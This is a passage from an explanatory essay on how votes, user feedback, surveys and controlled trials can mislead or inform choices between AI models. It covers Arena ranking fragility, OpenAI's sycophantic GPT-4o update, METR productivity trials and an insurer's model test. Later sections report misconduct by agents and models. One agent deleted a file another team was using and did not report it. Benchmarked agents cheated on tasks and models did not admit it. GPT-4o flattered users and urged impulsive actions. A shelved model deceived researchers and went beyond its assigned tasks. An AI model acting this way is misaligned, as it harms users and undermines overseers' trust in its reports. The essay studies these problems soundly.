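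A lottery is of little use to a person choosing one subscription, but the models it gives a positive probability make a reasonable shortlist. The robust method requires only a record of which group each vote came from, so it can work with existing data. The pluralistic ranking requires many answers from each person, but it can find groups that nobody has named. Grouping by language, for example, would treat Ines and Paul as the same kind of user because both write in English.

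### The case for one ranking

A single ranking is easy to read and uses all the votes. In the 89,000-vote study, each model appeared about 3,400 times, so the typical error in its overall win share was under one percentage point. A language with 1,000 votes has about 38 appearances per model and a typical error of about eight points. The global win share is more accurate for that language unless its speakers' real preferences differ from everyone else's by more than about eight points. Adjusting the global score only as far as the language's own votes justify would usually be more accurate than using either the global or the language-specific score alone.

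People also seem to agree fairly well about large gaps between models. In most Arena prompt categories, the ranking of strong and weak models stays close to the overall one. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building data dashboards, got the same order with three ways of combining the results. Leaving out any one topic reversed the order of at most two of the 28 model pairs. Because a model judged those comparisons, they can't show how much people would differ.

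### How few votes can change the winner

The very top of a ranking is much less secure. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another.

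In both of those votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Under Bradley-Terry, losing a matchup that a model had a 90% chance of winning lowers its score nearly twice as much as losing an even one. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader in some of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 |
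| Arena, images | 28 | 29,845 |
| Arena, web search | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. But it compared only six models, and a wide gap at the top would also make the ranking more robust. The basketball result also suggests that a close race is enough to make the leader's position fragile, even when nobody disputes who won each game.

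These are worst cases, chosen with full knowledge of the votes. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that random changes barely affected the overall order, while reversing three well-chosen votes in the same Arena data changed the leader. Moving the lower model far enough ahead that the two margins of error no longer overlapped took 13 times as many changes on average. The two GPT-4 versions were close to tied, so a reader who treated them as tied would not have been misled when they swapped places.

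The fragility matters more if someone is trying to cheat. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking.

### What a rank difference means for one reader

It helps to start by converting ranks into points. On Arena's November leaderboard, for example, the first-place model leads the fifteenth by 34 points, which amounts to a win rate of only 55%. Paul, though, cares about whether he himself would prefer the higher-ranked model in the long run.

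The share of users who are better off with the higher-ranked model depends on how much users differ. Suppose each person's gap between two models varies around the average gap in a bell curve with standard deviation s, in logits. That share is then Φ(average gap / s), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Researchers haven't measured s directly for today's leading models, so the table uses two plausible values.

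| Gap in points | Average win rate | Better off with the higher-ranked model, s = 0.2 | Same, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 61% | 56% |
| 34 | 55% | 84% | 69% |
| 100 | 64% | over 99% | 92% |
| 200 | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a 34-point gap, between a sixth and a third of users would do better with the fifteenth model than with the first. With a 10-point gap, the ranking is only slightly better than a coin toss for any one person. Paul can therefore ignore the order of the top fifteen, pick two or three that suit his budget and do well on prompts like his, and compare them on his own lesson plans with the names hidden. He can probably leave out a model 200 points behind, unless he needs something that few Arena voters ask for, such as lessons in Welsh.

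## Release and purchasing decisions based on user feedback

Arena asks every visitor for a vote, but a developer deciding whether to keep a change to its chatbot hears mostly from people who volunteer feedback. Similarly, a company buying a model hears mostly from employees who love or hate the one they already use.

### Who gives feedback

Suppose a developer makes its chatbot's answers shorter, and 70% of its 100,000 users like the change. People who are mildly pleased rarely do anything about it. If 1% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 5% of the annoyed ones press thumbs-down, the developer receives 700 thumbs-up and 1,500 thumbs-down, so 68% of the feedback on a popular change is negative. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever

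response rate of the annoyed / response rate of the pleased > number pleased / number annoyed

which in this case means a ratio above 70/30, or about 2.3.

If half of the annoyed users then cancel within a month and the remaining users keep clicking at the same rate, the next month brings 700 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down. The negative share of ratings falls from 68% to 52%, and the share of remaining users who like the change rises from 70% to 82%. The developer could easily conclude that people are getting used to shorter answers, when the percentages changed because 15,000 customers left.

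In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a random group of users and the old version to another. A general reluctance to click affects both groups equally, so it doesn't favor either version. But people with strong feelings still click more often, so they still count for more.

Public complaints are harder to interpret because nobody knows how many people had no complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user asked, and 3.4% describe irreversible or critical harm. A developer can use the collection to decide what to test for, but not to estimate how often agents misbehave. The developer can also learn little from it about users like Paul, since these sites attract programmers.

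Surveys have the same weakness when few people reply. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers about their AI tools, about 2% of the people it emailed responded. If half the people emailed were enthusiasts and 3% of them replied, and the other half were sceptics and 1% of them replied, the overall response rate would be 2%, but three quarters of the answers would come from enthusiasts.

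### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately and combines them into one model. It then runs automated tests and safety tests on the combined model, and experienced staff try it out. Finally, it runs an A/B test with a small number of users to compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

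OpenAI's April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals that guide training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Say the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and user clicks add two. If clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery changes the total reward by

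−1 × (1 − w) + 2 × w = 3w − 1

so training discourages flattery as long as w is below a third. Starting from a weight of 20%, two changes that each add ten points would leave flattery with a small penalty if tested one at a time (−0.1). Together they would reward it (+0.2).

The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI followed the user feedback and released the model.

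OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result with more confidence, since people tend to rate flattering answers higher. A click records that someone liked an answer when they read it, but OpenAI treated clicks as a measure of whether the update was good for users. Feedback did help expose the problem after the release, when it was among the signals the company watched over the weekend. One flattering answer can seem reasonable to the person who gets it, and the pattern is probably much easier to see once thousands of people compare the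 answers they got.

Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers are uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Then only a quarter of the updates that worry them are faulty (0.06 / 0.24). A developer that cancelled every update that worried its testers would mostly cancel good ones, but a one-in-four chance of a serious fault easily justifies a week of targeted tests.

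OpenAI said it would now let problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It had not announced its April update, but said it would now announce even subtle ones. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, so their average rating won't mean much, but they can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a click.

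### Withdrawing GPT-4o and bringing it back

The day after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman responded to complaints by saying that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using the old model and that OpenAI would "watch usage" while deciding how long to offer older models (quoted by Willison). The company permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months later.

Feedback served different purposes in these decisions. Removing the old model for everyone makes sense only if the new one is at least as good for nearly every user. A higher average rating can't show that, and neither could the blind tests of the two models, which had almost even results.

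Bringing a model back as an option requires much less evidence. The complaints showed that some people missed GPT-4o a great deal, though not how many, and users who preferred GPT-5 lost nothing when GPT-4o returned. So OpenAI was probably right to respond to the complaints, even if they came from a small minority.

Usage is a reasonable measure of how many people want an old model, but it counts someone who depends on the model every day the same as someone who opened it out of curiosity. It leaves out people who had already cancelled in August and people who would have liked the model but didn't pay for Plus. It will also tend to fall however good the model is, because new subscribers start with the default and many never look at the alternatives.

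A developer could measure the loss more directly by removing the old model from a random sample of its users. With invented numbers, suppose 100,000 subscribers still use it and the developer removes it for 5,000 of them. If 10% of that group cancel within a month, compared with 3% of the others, then retiring the model for everyone would lead to about 7,000 extra cancellations. At $20 a month each, that is roughly $1.7 million a year in lost revenue, which the developer can compare with the cost of keeping the model running. This estimate leaves out users who were unhappy but stayed.

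### Feeling faster and being faster

Users' ratings can be wrong even about things they seem well placed to judge, such as whether a tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

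The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their working time by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings than the programmers did, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers could generally tell a long task from a short one, since their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time those tasks took. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may well feel like less time, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that people were trading speed for ease.

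The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show how well people can judge which of two models makes them faster. The error cancels out if both models make work feel easier by the same amount, but it matters when one is more pleasant to use, which is often what people disagree about. The 19% figure applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with models that are now very old.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025. For ten programmers from the first trial, AI now reduced working time by 18%, with a margin of error from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with a margin of error from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. AI had probably begun to save time, but both results are consistent with no effect.

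The researchers consider these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because programmers chose whether to join and which tasks to submit. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. For example, suppose people withhold 30% of their tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take but saves only 4% on the rest. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%, but the trial would measure only 4%.

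People's own estimates are much higher. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR expected a gap like this, because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

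A company that counts activity can make a similar mistake. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), programmers using AI tools write much more code, but the amount of new software they release doesn't rise as much.

METR's newer *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how to compare two models by results. People were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure could be quite different for other work. Still, a buyer can put a price on 3.6 saved hours much more easily than on a 60% win rate.

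### Work that only looks finished

Users can also rate an answer highly because they don't know how the model produced it. An AI agent may take a shortcut that satisfies whoever checks the work without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat this way across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

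| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Small gaps near the top of the table therefore don't mean much, but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be chance. Knowing who developed a model doesn't reliably predict its cheating rate. Two Google models are 55 points apart, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor.

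The rates also depend on the test. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, gave five models hacking exercises with explicit rules, and they cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs (The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Those were different models, most of them older, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Neither set measures how often a model would cheat in an ordinary office, where it may have fewer opportunities.

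Undetected cheating can lead users to prefer the worse model. For example, model A might complete 70% of its jobs and report that it failed at the rest, while model B completes 60% and cheats on another 25%. If users catch one cheat in five, B appears to succeed 80% of the time, so most users will prefer it. Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and called the cheating wrong less than half the time.

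A buyer still has to decide which failures matter. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in web pages and other material an agent reads. A company whose agents handle email from strangers might care more about that than about shortcuts. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

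### A model that users never got to rate

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But in internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

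Users might well have liked GPT-6.1 Astra. If an agent oversteps its instructions once in 500 tasks, someone who gives it 20 tasks a week will encounter this about twice a year, may not notice it, and can honestly rate the other tasks highly. A developer that runs 5,000 test tasks should see about ten cases and can read the full record of each. Internal tests are therefore much better than ratings at finding rare, serious faults.

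In April 2025, OpenAI released a model because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts, but this time it held back a more capable model because of its own test results. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. That is consistent with OpenAI having used the delay to fix the problem, though one outside test result can't confirm it.

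### How an organization can choose a model

An organization can avoid most of these problems because it knows who its users are and can give them tasks. For example, a hypothetical insurer with 400 claims handlers, who mostly write letters, and 200 analysts, who mostly write code, wants to choose between models A and B.

The insurer should first draw tasks at random from everything each group did in the last three months, including work that nobody gave to an AI. If it used only tasks that staff had already brought to their current model, it would test both models on what the current one does well. It draws 190 tasks per group, 40 for adjusting prompts and 150 for the test.

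Next it fixes the exact version of each model, the effort setting, the tools and the standing instructions. The staff's existing prompts probably suit the model they already use, so the same person spends one day revising the prompts for each model, making at most 20 revisions and using only the 40 tasks set aside.

Each model then does every test task twice, in separate sessions, so that one lucky answer doesn't decide a task. Three people who do this work judge each of the 300 resulting pairs, with the model names hidden and the left-right order random. They also mark whether each answer is good enough to use, in case the right choice is to buy neither model.

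That makes 900 votes per group. With 30 judges per group and four minutes per vote, each judge spends two hours. If each of the 60 judges also votes again on five pairs a week later, the insurer gets 300 repeat votes, enough to see whether judges agree with themselves noticeably more than with each other.

The 900 votes are worth less than 900 independent ones, because six of them concern each task. If m is the number of votes per task and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same task, then

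effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, which is a guess, the 900 votes count as 360 independent votes, and the typical error in the win rate is 2.6 percentage points. The error would be 4.1 points with one vote on each of 150 tasks, and 1.7 points with one vote on each of 900 different tasks. Adding tasks therefore reduces the error more than adding judges does.

The judges are also a sample of the staff. If their long-run preferences have a standard deviation of ten points, choosing 30 of them adds an error of 10/√30, or 1.8 points. Combining the two errors gives 3.2 points, and a margin of error of about six points either way. The insurer might get these results:

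| Group | Staff | A's win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handlers | 400 | 42% | 36% to 48% |
| Analysts | 200 | 62% | 56% to 68% |
| All staff, weighted by group size | 600 | 49% | 44% to 53% |

The separate results suggest that handlers should have B and analysts should have A. A manager who saw only the last row would call the models tied and buy the cheaper one.

Before paying for both, the insurer should check whether these preferences match the results of the work. It can list analysts' tasks in advance, assign each one to A or B at random, and time it. If times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the insurer wants to detect a difference of five minutes, it needs about 256 tasks on each model. At four tasks a day each, 26 analysts can finish all 512 in a five-day week.

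Suppose A saves five minutes per task, or 20 minutes a day for each analyst. With 220 working days and labor at $60 an hour, giving the analysts A instead of B is worth about $880,000 a year. If a second contract, including its security review and training, costs $150,000 a year, it pays for itself once A saves each analyst 3.4 minutes a day. The margin of error on the measured saving runs from about 6 to 34 minutes a day, so even the low end would cover the cost of the contract.

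For the handlers, the important outcome is whether the letters are right. Suppose 4% of B's letters and 2% of A's state the wrong amount. If 400 handlers each send 20 letters a day, they would send 160 more wrong letters a day with B than with A. The judges could easily miss this difference, because the 300 test letters from each model would contain only about 12 errors for B and six for A. Confirming it would take roughly 1,140 letters per model, but a simple program can check them by comparing the amount in each letter with the claim file. If the difference is real, the insurer should either give A to everyone or run that program on every letter before it goes out.

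Offering two models makes sense when the organization can identify in advance groups that do better with different models, and when the gain is worth more than the second contract costs. If the groups differ only in the style of answer they like, one model with a standing instruction for each group may work as well, and the organization can test that first.

An organization that has paid for both models should give each group its own default and let anyone switch. If preferences within each group follow a bell curve with a ten-point standard deviation, about 12% of analysts are better off with B and 21% of handlers with A.

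The insurer should also keep the test tasks, because a supplier can change a model without telling its customers, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The insurer can rerun the prompts and automatic checks every month at little cost, and bring back the judges when the error rate or the typical length of the answers changes more than it usually does between runs.
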